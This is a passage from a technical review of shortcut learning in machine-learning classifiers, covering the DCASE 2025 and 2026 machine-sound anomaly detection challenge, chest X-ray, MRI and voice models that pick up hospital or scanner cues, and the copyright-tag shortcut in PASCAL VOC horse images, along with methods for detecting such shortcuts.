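*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) sets out that year's rules. For each machine, entrants received 1,000 clips of normal operation, each 6 to 10 seconds long. Familiar conditions accounted for 990 of them, and only 10 came from shifted conditions, in which the speed, load, microphone position, background noise or something similar had changed. The organisers recorded the machines in laboratories and mixed in noise from factories and suburbs. The test had 200 clips per machine, covering normal and faulty operation in both sets of conditions. A detector had to give each clip a fault score and apply one threshold to all clips, with no information about which conditions a clip came from.

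The challenge computes two AUROCs for each machine. The familiar AUROC compares all the faulty clips with healthy clips from the familiar conditions, and the shifted AUROC compares the same faulty clips with healthy clips from the shifted conditions. If the shifted AUROC is below 50%, a healthy machine in shifted conditions usually gets a higher fault score than a broken one.

Under this scoring, a detector that responds only to the change of conditions can get a high familiar AUROC without recognising faults. Suppose that half of the faulty clips come from each set of conditions, and that a detector gives every shifted clip a score of 1 and every familiar clip a score of 0. Compared with familiar healthy clips, the shifted faults rank higher and the familiar faults tie, so the familiar AUROC is (1 + ½)/2, or 75%. Compared with shifted healthy clips, the shifted faults tie and the familiar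 faults rank lower, so the shifted AUROC is (½ + 0)/2, or 25%. The average of the two figures is 50%, the level expected from chance, which shows that the detector can't recognise faults.

The official score is the harmonic mean of these AUROCs and a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. When results are uneven, the harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average. For example, AUROCs of 90% and 45% have an ordinary average of 67.5% but a harmonic mean of 60%.

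### The gap in the baseline system

The organisers' baseline is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The baseline turns each clip into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and processes five successive columns, or 640 numbers, at a time. Training on healthy clips reduces the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. A new clip's fault score is the average of this difference, assuming that the network rebuilds unfamiliar sounds badly. But a healthy machine running at a new speed also sounds unfamiliar, so the baseline can flag it as faulty.

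The 2025 figures below are from Nishida and colleagues, for the machines that entrants used to develop their systems. The 2026 figures are from the results published by DCASE (2026), for the machines in the final test:

| Edition | Machine | Familiar AUROC | Shifted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Toy car | 71.1% | 53.3% |
| 2025 | Toy train | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| 2025 | Bearing | 66.5% | 53.2% |
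| 2025 | Fan | 71.0% | 38.8% |
| 2025 | Gearbox | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| 2025 | Slide rail | 70.1% | 48.8% |
| 2025 | Valve | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| 2025 | Harmonic mean | 66.8% | 51.4% |
| 2026 | Toy drone | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| 2026 | Toothbrush | 59.0% | 64.3% |
| 2026 | Sewing machine | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| 2026 | Sander | 67.1% | 44.0% |
| 2026 | Blower and dust collector | 69.5% | 88.4% |
| 2026 | Harmonic mean | 66.1% | 57.3% |

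The fan has the widest gap. A healthy fan in shifted conditions scored higher than a faulty fan about 61% of the time. The fan's two AUROCs average 54.9%, so much of its familiar AUROC may come from the change of conditions. For three of the 12 machines, the shifted AUROC was higher, so a shift doesn't always make a healthy machine sound more faulty. The average gap was smaller in 2026, but the baseline was the same in both years and only the machines and recordings had changed, so the smaller gap isn't a sign of progress.

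A second version of the baseline measures how much each error differs from the errors typical of the familiar training clips and from those typical of the shifted ones, then keeps the smaller difference. This should make it less likely to mistake normal shifts for faults, but it has only ten training clips with examples of such shifts. For the 2025 fan, the AUROC on shifted clips stayed at 38.6%. For a toy car in the 2026 development data, it rose from 37.9% to 53.2%, according to *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026).

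Choosing a threshold was also a problem. In the final test of 2025, the second version flagged every clip, so it caught 100% of the faults on all eight machines with a precision of 50% (DCASE, 2025).

### Telling machines apart instead of finding faults

Many entrants train a classifier instead, even though they have no faulty clips. The method works like this:

1. Label each healthy clip with something already known, such as which machine made the sound or how fast it was running.
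2. Train a network to predict this label from the sound.
3. Run the network on a new clip and note p, the probability that it gives to the correct label.
4. Use −ln p as the fault score. A clip with a p of 95% scores 0.05, and one with a p of 20% scores 1.61.

In a common variation, the fault score is the distance between the network's internal features for the new clip and those for the nearest healthy training clips. This also works when nobody knows the new clip's label.

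In theory, a network must learn fine details of how each healthy machine sounds to tell similar machines apart, and damage often disturbs those details. An autoencoder has to rebuild everything in the clip, so loud background noise can account for most of its error.

A classifier trained to identify machines by their sound can take shortcuts too. Suppose a company has two pumps of the same model and a compressor hums near pump A only. The classifier can tell the pumps apart by the hum. If pump A develops a fault while the compressor is running, the classifier still gives "pump A" a probability of 99%, and the fault score is only 0.01, so the detector misses the fault. If someone switches the compressor off while pump A is healthy, the probability might fall to 10% and the score rise to 2.3, causing a false alarm.

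A change in a machine's speed setting can also be mistaken for a fault. A network that learns to tell two speeds apart by the motor's pitch may become less confident when a healthy machine runs at a third speed. It may still be confident when a gear tooth breaks, because the pitch hardly changes.

In the 2026 edition of the challenge, the distance between the microphones and the machine and the laboratory layout differed between machine types but stayed the same within each type. A classifier trained to tell those types apart could use the acoustics of the room, much as the networks in the SKF experiment apparently used the resonances of the rig.

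### How the best systems compare

Classification was common among the leading teams of 2025 but wasn't essential. The teams in first, fourth and fifth place took large networks that others had trained on general audio and trained them further to recognise settings or conditions. The third-placed team trained small classifiers from scratch. The second-placed team used only large networks, without training them further.

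The top three systems had official scores of 61.6, 61.6 and 61.2, compared with 56.5 for the better baseline. The winner's AUROC, combined over the two sets of conditions as a harmonic mean, ranged from 90.2% for a screw feeder to 44.4% for a remote-controlled toy car. A harmonic mean can't be lower than both of the values it combines, so on the toy car the winning system did worse than guessing, which would give 50%, in at least one set of conditions.

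Of the 35 teams, 25 beat the baselines in shifted conditions, but only six did in familiar conditions and four in both. Nishida and colleagues found that, among the top 20 teams, those with a higher AUROC in one set of conditions tended to have a lower AUROC in the other. The scoring probably explains part of this. A system that gives all shifted clips higher scores more often ranks shifted faults above familiar healthy clips, but it also more often ranks shifted healthy clips above familiar faults.

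Two 2026 entries from one team show the trade-off between performance in familiar and shifted conditions. One had an AUROC of 71.3% in familiar conditions and 55.2% in shifted ones, while the other had 62.1% and 66.1%. Their official scores were similar, at 60.2 and 61.0. On the toy drone, a third entry from the same team erred in the opposite direction from the baseline, with 39.1% in familiar conditions and 83.1% in shifted ones.

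The 2026 winner, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), had an official score of 70.2, compared with 65.5 for the next team and 59.8 for the better baseline. Its combined AUROC, the harmonic mean of its AUROCs in the two sets of conditions, ranged from 68.4% for the toothbrush to 88.6% for the blower. Even if its AUROC for the toothbrush was 100% in one set of conditions, it must have been at least 51.9% in the other. The minimum is higher for the other four machines, so the system did no worse than guessing on any machine in either set of conditions.

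The system would still be a poor alarm. At the threshold its designers chose, it caught about 46% of the sander's faults, and about 29% of its sander alarms were false. It caught all of the blower's faults, but about 39% of its blower alarms were false.

*The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 4* (Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues, 2026), which describes entries for Task 2 despite its title, explains how the winning entry dealt with noise. The 2026 edition supplied each clip as two simultaneous recordings, one from a microphone near the machine and one from further away, where the background is relatively louder. The team trained networks on simulated pairs of this kind to produce the features of the clean sound, then looked for faults in those features. This removes some background cues, but the effect of a change in the machine's speed would remain because it is part of the machine's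 own sound.

### Rules that limit the use of known settings

The organisers have gradually removed much of the information about settings that a detector could use. Since 2022, systems have had to work without being given the conditions of a test clip. Until that year, the data for each machine type also came in several sections, which gave classifiers an obvious set of labels to learn. In those years, the final test used the same machine types as the development data, so entrants could tune a system separately for each type.

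*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023) introduced a harder version of the task, with one section per machine type and entirely new types in the final test. Classifiers could no longer use section labels but could still use the recorded settings. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2024 Challenge Task 2* (2024) announced that the organisers would hide these settings for several machine types. They hid them again in 2025 for four of the eight machines in the final test, and in 2026 for two of the five.

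The organisers justify these changes mainly as realistic, since a customer may own only one machine of a new type, have no recordings of faults and not know the machine's settings. The new machine types also expose systems that fit the development data too closely. One 2025 entrant reported AUROCs above 90% on three development machines, for which entrants had the correct answers, but came 121st in the final test, behind both baselines.

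It is less clear whether hiding the settings made systems rely on them less. The ten best teams of 2025 tended to do worse in familiar conditions on machines whose settings the organisers had disclosed. One would expect this if the labels encouraged classifiers to learn the settings instead of the machine's health. But there were only four machines of each kind, and Nishida and colleagues say the connection is uncertain.

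Since 2025, the rules have also provided ways to make the background less useful as a cue. That year, entrants received 100 extra clips for each machine, containing either the machine without background noise or only the noise. Some of the top ten teams made these clips a separate class, so that a classifier could no longer identify the machine from the noise alone. Others mixed the noise into training clips to give each machine many different backgrounds.

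### What the detectors respond to

*How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection at Test* (2026) tested detectors without information about which machine made each clip. Performance dropped, and the size of the drop was strongly related to how well each detector could identify the machine from the sound. Recognising the machine is therefore an important part of how these systems work, but this result does not show whether they recognise it by its motor, the room or the background.

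Buck and colleagues' experiments, which removed frequency bands from machine sounds, can't settle this either, because a band may contain sound from both the machine and the background. A more direct test is to give a classifier only the background, as medical researchers have done with their own data. The noise-only clips from 2025 would suit this test. If a classifier can identify the right machine from these clips much more often than chance, the background is enough to tell which machine it is.

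That result wouldn't prove that the classifier relies on the background when the machine is also audible. To check, a researcher could combine the clean sound of one machine with the noise from another and see which label the classifier assigns. Varying the noise while keeping the machine sound fixed would also show how much the fault score depends on the background.

### A cough planted in speech

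In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a known cue to their data so that they would not have to guess which cue a model used. They inserted a cough at a random moment in every "happy" recording in a set of emotional speech, and left the angry, sad and neutral recordings unchanged. A network trained on the original recordings recognised happiness with an AUROC of 76.1%, and one trained with the coughs reached 94.3%. The test recordings had the coughs too, so the score gave no sign that the network was using a shortcut.

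They then checked whether an explanation method could find the cough. Like LIME, the method silences different selections of tenth-of-a-second segments. It then trains a random forest to predict the network's score for "happy" from which segments are silent, and treats the segments that help the prediction most as the most important.

On average, a segment with a cough ranked above one without 92% of the time. In one example, the method rated the cough as the most important part of the recording. For the network trained on the original speech, the method mainly highlighted the word "great", but it also gave the cough some importance. A highlighted cough therefore shows that the sound affects the network's output, but it doesn't show that the network learned to treat coughs as a sign of happiness. The comparison with a network trained on clean data made the difference clear, but a developer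 who doesn't know about the flaw won't have such a network.

Coughs are also easy to find because they are short and anyone can recognise them. A compressor hum that lasts for the whole clip is harder to find, because silencing a few segments leaves the hum in all the others and no segment stands out. To detect reliance on the hum, an engineer would have to remove its frequencies throughout the clip or replace the background.

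Bolaños and colleagues also tested how to choose between explanation methods, using recordings in which they knew where the relevant sounds occurred. In one task, a network counted the bass drum hits in drum recordings. A version of SHAP was the worst at locating those hits but scored best on a removal test that silenced the highlighted segments. Masking segments with noise worked better for the drums, while silence worked better for recordings of speech, music and dogs.

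An explanation method that finds coughs may therefore fail on machine sounds, so an engineer should first try it on a planted cue that resembles the suspected one. For a detector that classifies machines, the engineer could add a faint, steady tone to every healthy training clip of one pump. If the detector relies on the tone, removing it from a healthy test clip will raise the fault score, and adding it to a faulty clip will lower the score. If the explanation method misses the tone in such a detector, it is unlikely to find a real hum.

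## X-rays and patient recordings: recognising the hospital

Medical researchers have measured this kind of failure more closely than engineers have, because hospitals hold images of many thousands of patients, often with a record of the scanner and the ward. A hospital corresponds to a plant, a scanner to a sensor and a patient to a bearing. The X-ray studies below keep all images of a patient on one side of the split, the equivalent of a bearing-wise split. This stops a model from recognising patients, but the model can still recognise the hospital, and some hospitals have far more sick patients than others.

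The studies that exposed the problem date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks that are now old. Researchers have since worked mostly on the harder question of whether a model whose features identify the hospital uses that information in its diagnosis.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, for external validation, which means testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. These are the AUROCs:

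| Training data | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 77.3% | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 86.2% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 93.1% | 73.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 93.1% on the mixed test set, but a much lower one on X-rays from either hospital alone. In the mixed set, many comparisons are between a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and one without it from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those two correctly. About 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of those without pneumonia. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore has an AUROC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2, or about 86%, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried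 such a rule on their test set and got 86.1%.

The same network also scored highest in Indiana, so mixing the hospitals inflated its test score without obviously making the network worse elsewhere. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain.

Another network identified the hospital from the image correctly for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image.

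The same problem occurs within a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

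To find out whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on both hospitals mixed | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
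| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The score on familiar hospitals rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the disease. The fall in Indiana is less certain, since the confidence intervals for the first and third rows overlap. The experiment is still better evidence of a shortcut than a lower score at a new hospital alone, because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease and kept the rest of the design the same.

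### Hip fractures and matched patients

Researchers can also break the link in the test set by choosing healthy patients who resemble the sick ones in everything but the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), with 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their model had an AUROC of 78% on ordinary test data. A model that used no image, only facts such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, reached 89%.

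The matching worked as follows:

1. Take all 207 test X-rays that show a fracture.
2. Calculate how much each X-ray without a fracture differs from each of these in the recorded variables. Gower's method gives every variable a difference between 0 and 1 and averages them. Suppose two patients differ in age by an eighth of the full range, have different sexes and used the same scanner. The result is (0.125 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.375.
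3. Pair each fracture with the most similar X-ray that has none, using each X-ray only once.
4. Test the existing model on the pairs without retraining it.

With randomly chosen healthy X-rays, the AUROC was 77%. Matching on age and sex lowered it only to 76%. It fell to 67% when the researchers also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they added the scanner and other hospital variables, it fell to 52%, which is consistent with guessing.

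The model had therefore detected fractures through their links with these variables. Its design made this likely, because it reduced each X-ray to ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, and the reduction may have removed the detail needed to detect a thin crack in a bone.

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to another team's hip fracture model, and its AUROC stayed at 99%. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail, so markers at the edge of the image were less likely to affect it. However, its data included fewer variables to match on. Matching can show that a score depended on the recorded variables, but a model that passes the test may still rely on something nobody recorded.

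An engineer could match healthy and faulty recordings on speed, load, sensor position and date. Matching on speed alone could be as uninformative as matching on age and sex was here.

### COVID-19 and what a new hospital can miss

In the first months of the pandemic, researchers often took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their healthy ones from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in a journal in 2021), using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH.

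DeGrave and colleagues' networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on data from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. To check whether the Spanish patients had less visible disease, the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

Maps of the regions important to the network highlighted the left and right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from a single pair of images, but the swap is more direct evidence than the maps because it changes the suspected cue without changing the lungs.

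The performance that remained in Spain may also have depended on cues other than signs of disease. In both collections, networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and either could be linked to COVID-19. Zech and colleagues describe a related problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube, which works at every hospital but fails for patients who still need a diagnosis. External validation can expose only the cues that differ between hospitals.

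*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for particular cues in the data before anyone built a diagnostic model. It used detectors for image properties such as sharpness and contrast. If such a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in any of three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

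DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The equivalent for machines is to record healthy operation and every fault on every rig.

### External validation since 2025

Recent chest X-ray results show a smaller loss of performance at new hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH data and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The first network's average AUROC fell only from 85.7% to 82.4% on the findings shared by the NIH and Stanford data. On those shared by the NIH and Hanoi data, it rose from 82.9% to 89.3%, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, whereas software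 had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

The alarm thresholds transferred badly. At the NIH, the first network caught 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs. With the same threshold, it caught about one of the 121 cases at Stanford, although its AUROC for that finding was above 82%. A network trained on data from one hospital can't learn differences between hospitals as a shortcut, but its scores can still all shift together at another hospital. Adding heat maps to the network's own confidence improved detection of the resulting errors by at most 1.1 points of AUROC.

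In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) describe a more serious failure. They graded liver scarring in 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. The share of patients with the most severe stage ranged from 38% to 61% across the scanners. A random forest trained on data from all three recognised that stage on one of the scanners with an AUROC of 72.6%. The AUROC fell to 17.1% when they left that scanner out of training.

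The forest had ranked most of the severe cases below the milder ones. When Pritha and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that their software had cut out an empty region instead of the liver in 115 of the examinations, and that the effect of this error differed between scanners. They then deliberately added similar errors to corrected data, and the results of the ordinary test again barely changed.

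After correcting the error, they used a score that compares patients only within a scanner:

C = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Each pair consists of two patients from the same scanner at different stages of the disease, so a model gains nothing by recognising the scanner. On scanners left out of training, a neural network had a C of 64.6% and the forest scored 8.5 points lower, although the two had been indistinguishable when every scanner was in the training data. The comparison slightly favours the network, because one of the scanners was used to guide its development. Engineers could compute the same score for pairs of recordings made on the same machine at the same speed.

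### Reading the site and using it

Site prediction tests whether a model's features contain information about which hospital or scanner the data came from. Researchers train the model to recognise a disease, then freeze it and replace its final layer with a new one. They train the new layer to predict the hospital from the frozen features, and test it on new patients. Zech and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict the hospital, which shows only that the image contains this information.

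The features of large pre-trained models in 2026 still contain information about the scanner and the hospital. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using such features identified the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 with 85.7% accuracy and the institution out of 37 with 46.6% accuracy. Pritha and colleagues could identify the scanner from every set of features they tried, with AUROCs from 85.7% to 99.8%. But across 13 sets of features, how accurately the scanner could be identified did not predict how well the model worked on a new scanner.

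A cue that can be read from a model's features may therefore be harmless. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on tissue images that suppressed the hospital signal in a model's features. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 94.8% to 57.9%, while the AUROC for identifying the disease fell only from 98.2% to 96.1%. Most of the diagnostic performance evidently did not depend on the part of the hospital signal that the experiment removed.

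*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to measure use directly, in networks that recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The final layer multiplies the features by a set of weights w for each body part. Another final layer, trained on the same features, has weights v for each scanner. The method calculates

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

A value near 0 means the two sets of weights point in unrelated directions. The features identified the scanner with an AUROC of 91.4%, but the values were close to 0, so the researchers concluded that the network did not use this information. To check the method, they trained networks on data in which most images of each body part came from a single scanner. The values rose, although the accuracy stayed about the same.

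This check shows that the method can detect a strong shortcut, but a cosine of 0 doesn't rule one out. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their outputs have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, because the first feature dominates both.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead varied how strongly a network encodes an attribute and observed whether its errors changed. Their main example was the patient's age in networks that detect fluid around the lungs. The test has five steps:

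1. Train a network with two outputs that share the same features, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five random starts each, which gave 125 networks.
3. Freeze each network and train a new final layer to predict age. The smaller its average error, the more strongly the features encode age.
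4. Measure how much the network's rates of correct and false alarms change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven error rates.

In the original data, the rank correlation between the age error and the unevenness was weak, at −0.22. The sign is negative because a larger age error means weaker encoding of age. Removing patients so that the sick ones were on average 11 years older than the others strengthened the correlation to −0.67. When the ages were balanced, the correlation was not distinguishable from zero.

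They also compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it. Error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data. Measuring how much age information the features contained therefore could not have shown which networks were misusing it.

The test is less convincing in borderline cases. In a network for skin conditions, acne was strongly linked to age, the features encoded age, and the errors varied with age. The correlation of −0.18 was not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the chest X-rays. They acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut without measuring its strength. The test also needs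 a record of the attribute for each patient, and a training method that changes how strongly the features encode it.

For a fault classifier, shaft speed could take the place of age. If the share of missed faults at each speed changes as the network encodes speed more strongly, the network is probably using speed to diagnose faults.

### Hiding the lungs and removing the speech

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites an earlier study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs in X-rays did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 models. A model that can diagnose a lung disease with the lungs covered must have another source of information. This test has the same limits as removing parts of a spectrogram. The original model may fail just because covered images are unfamiliar, and a model retrained on them may use different cues. A covered X-ray can also reveal medical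 information if the cover follows the outline of the lungs.

In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma applied the idea to recordings of patients' voices, looking for what they call Clever Hans effects. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from the silent parts of one collection, so they checked whether five others had the same flaw. They trained separate classifiers on the first second of each recording, the full recording, and its silences joined together, then repeated this after reducing the background noise with software. In most collections, the first second usually contained no speech.

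About 80% of the speakers were in the training set and the rest in the test set. The score is a weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores of the classes, weighted by their size. These results use features from a pre-trained speech network, one of three sets of features that Jouaiti and Ma tried:

| Collection and task | Speakers | First second | Full recording | Silences | Silences after noise reduction |
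|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO: impaired articulation | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ: depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz: Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS: place of recording | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Classifiers did at least as well on silence as on the full recording in three of the five collections. The clearest case is UCLASS, where every speaker stutters and the task was to name the place of recording. A score of 0.89 on silence shows that the background reveals where a recording was made, just as an X-ray reveals which hospital took it.

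The evidence about diagnosis is weaker. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so its test set had about three, and a score based on so few could easily be high or low by chance. In the depression data, 24% of the participants were depressed. If the test set had the same proportion, a model that always predicted "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The other two sets of features scored 0.66 and 0.67 on the silences, so the models using them may have learned nothing useful there.

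Neurovoz's makers report using the same equipment and surroundings for all participants, almost half of whom had Parkinson's disease. Guessing would score about 0.5, but classifiers using only the silences scored 0.65 to 0.71 across the three feature sets. The recording conditions may have been less uniform than the makers thought, but the silences can also contain breathing or faint throat sounds, which the disease might affect. Reducing the noise lowered the scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, but the noise-reduction software could have removed those sounds along with the background.

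Jouaiti and Ma don't claim to have identified the cues the classifiers used. In TORGO, the most important features measured loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, a classifier given the silences still scored 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue available.

The equivalent test for a fault classifier is to record each rig with the motor switched off and give the recording the label of the bearing inside. If a classifier can learn those labels, it must be learning them from something other than the bearing's vibration.

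### Where machines differ from patients

Medical researchers mostly have to remove the correlation between hospital and disease by selecting from existing records, because doctors can't give a patient pneumonia and repeating an X-ray at another hospital exposes the patient to more radiation. Zech and colleagues did this with a pool of more than 150,000 X-rays. Bearing collections are far too small for this approach. Paderborn's has six healthy bearings, too few to match each damaged bearing with a different healthy one. Making new recordings is the better option for machines, since an engineer can run the same damaged bearing at two speeds, move the sensor and then fit a healthy bearing in the same housing.

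The labels also differ. Engineers usually know what is wrong with a laboratory bearing, but an X-ray's label often depends on how a hospital's radiologists write their reports. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than for the other two hospitals. A network tested there may be partly predicting the wording of the report, and matching on scanners would not correct this.

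It is also harder to decide which cues a medical model should ignore. Older people break their hips more often, so removing all information about age could make a diagnosis worse. In most bearing collections, any link between speed and damage comes from the engineers' test plan, so a classifier can ignore it without losing useful information. A working plant is closer to the medical case, because machines that run fast may wear out sooner.

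## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: finding and removing shortcuts

Most of the medical tests look for a shortcut that researchers already suspect, such as the scanner or the patient's age. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unsuspected shortcut in a photograph collection that researchers had used for almost a decade. Image-recognition researchers have also developed several ways to repair a model once they know or suspect that it uses a shortcut.

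### A tag in the corner

The collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, has 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models trained to recognise them. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Both did about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision is high when the photographs a model ranks as most likely to contain a horse do contain one.

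About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left, and the older classifier relied on it. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network.

The copyright tag can't explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of the untagged photographs came from jumping competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles to recognise horses. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it treated a shipwreck on land as strong evidence against a boat.

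Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the models. The older classifier summarises several regions of the picture separately, so a tag that is always in the same corner affects the same few numbers each time. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet what similar animals look like, and only had to be adapted to the new labels.

### How relevance propagation divides a score

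The researchers found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Mey and Neufeld also tried on vibration. Starting from the output, each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixels receive the final shares. If z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, the relevance of unit i is

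R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Suppose a horse score of 6 comes from two units, with A contributing 4 and B contributing 2. A gets three quarters of its input from the tag and the rest from the horse, while B gets one quarter from the tag and the rest from the horse. The tag's relevance is then 4 × ¾ + 2 × ¼ = 3.5, and the horse's is 4 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 2.5. The two add up to 6 because each step only redistributes the score.

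The simple rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another, the rule assigns them 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. Researchers therefore use variants that, for example, add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for the two models, so the maps alone don't allow a fair comparison of the models. Erasing and pasting the tag gives much stronger evidence than the maps.

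### Sorting the maps into groups

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye, and a handful may not include the odd ones. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts them automatically:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class and shrink the maps to the same size.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Use spectral clustering to find groups of maps with strong links inside the group and weak links to other groups. The method calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If the maps fall into four well-separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.
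4. Have a person examine pictures from each group and decide whether the model had a good reason for its answer.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse photographs. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

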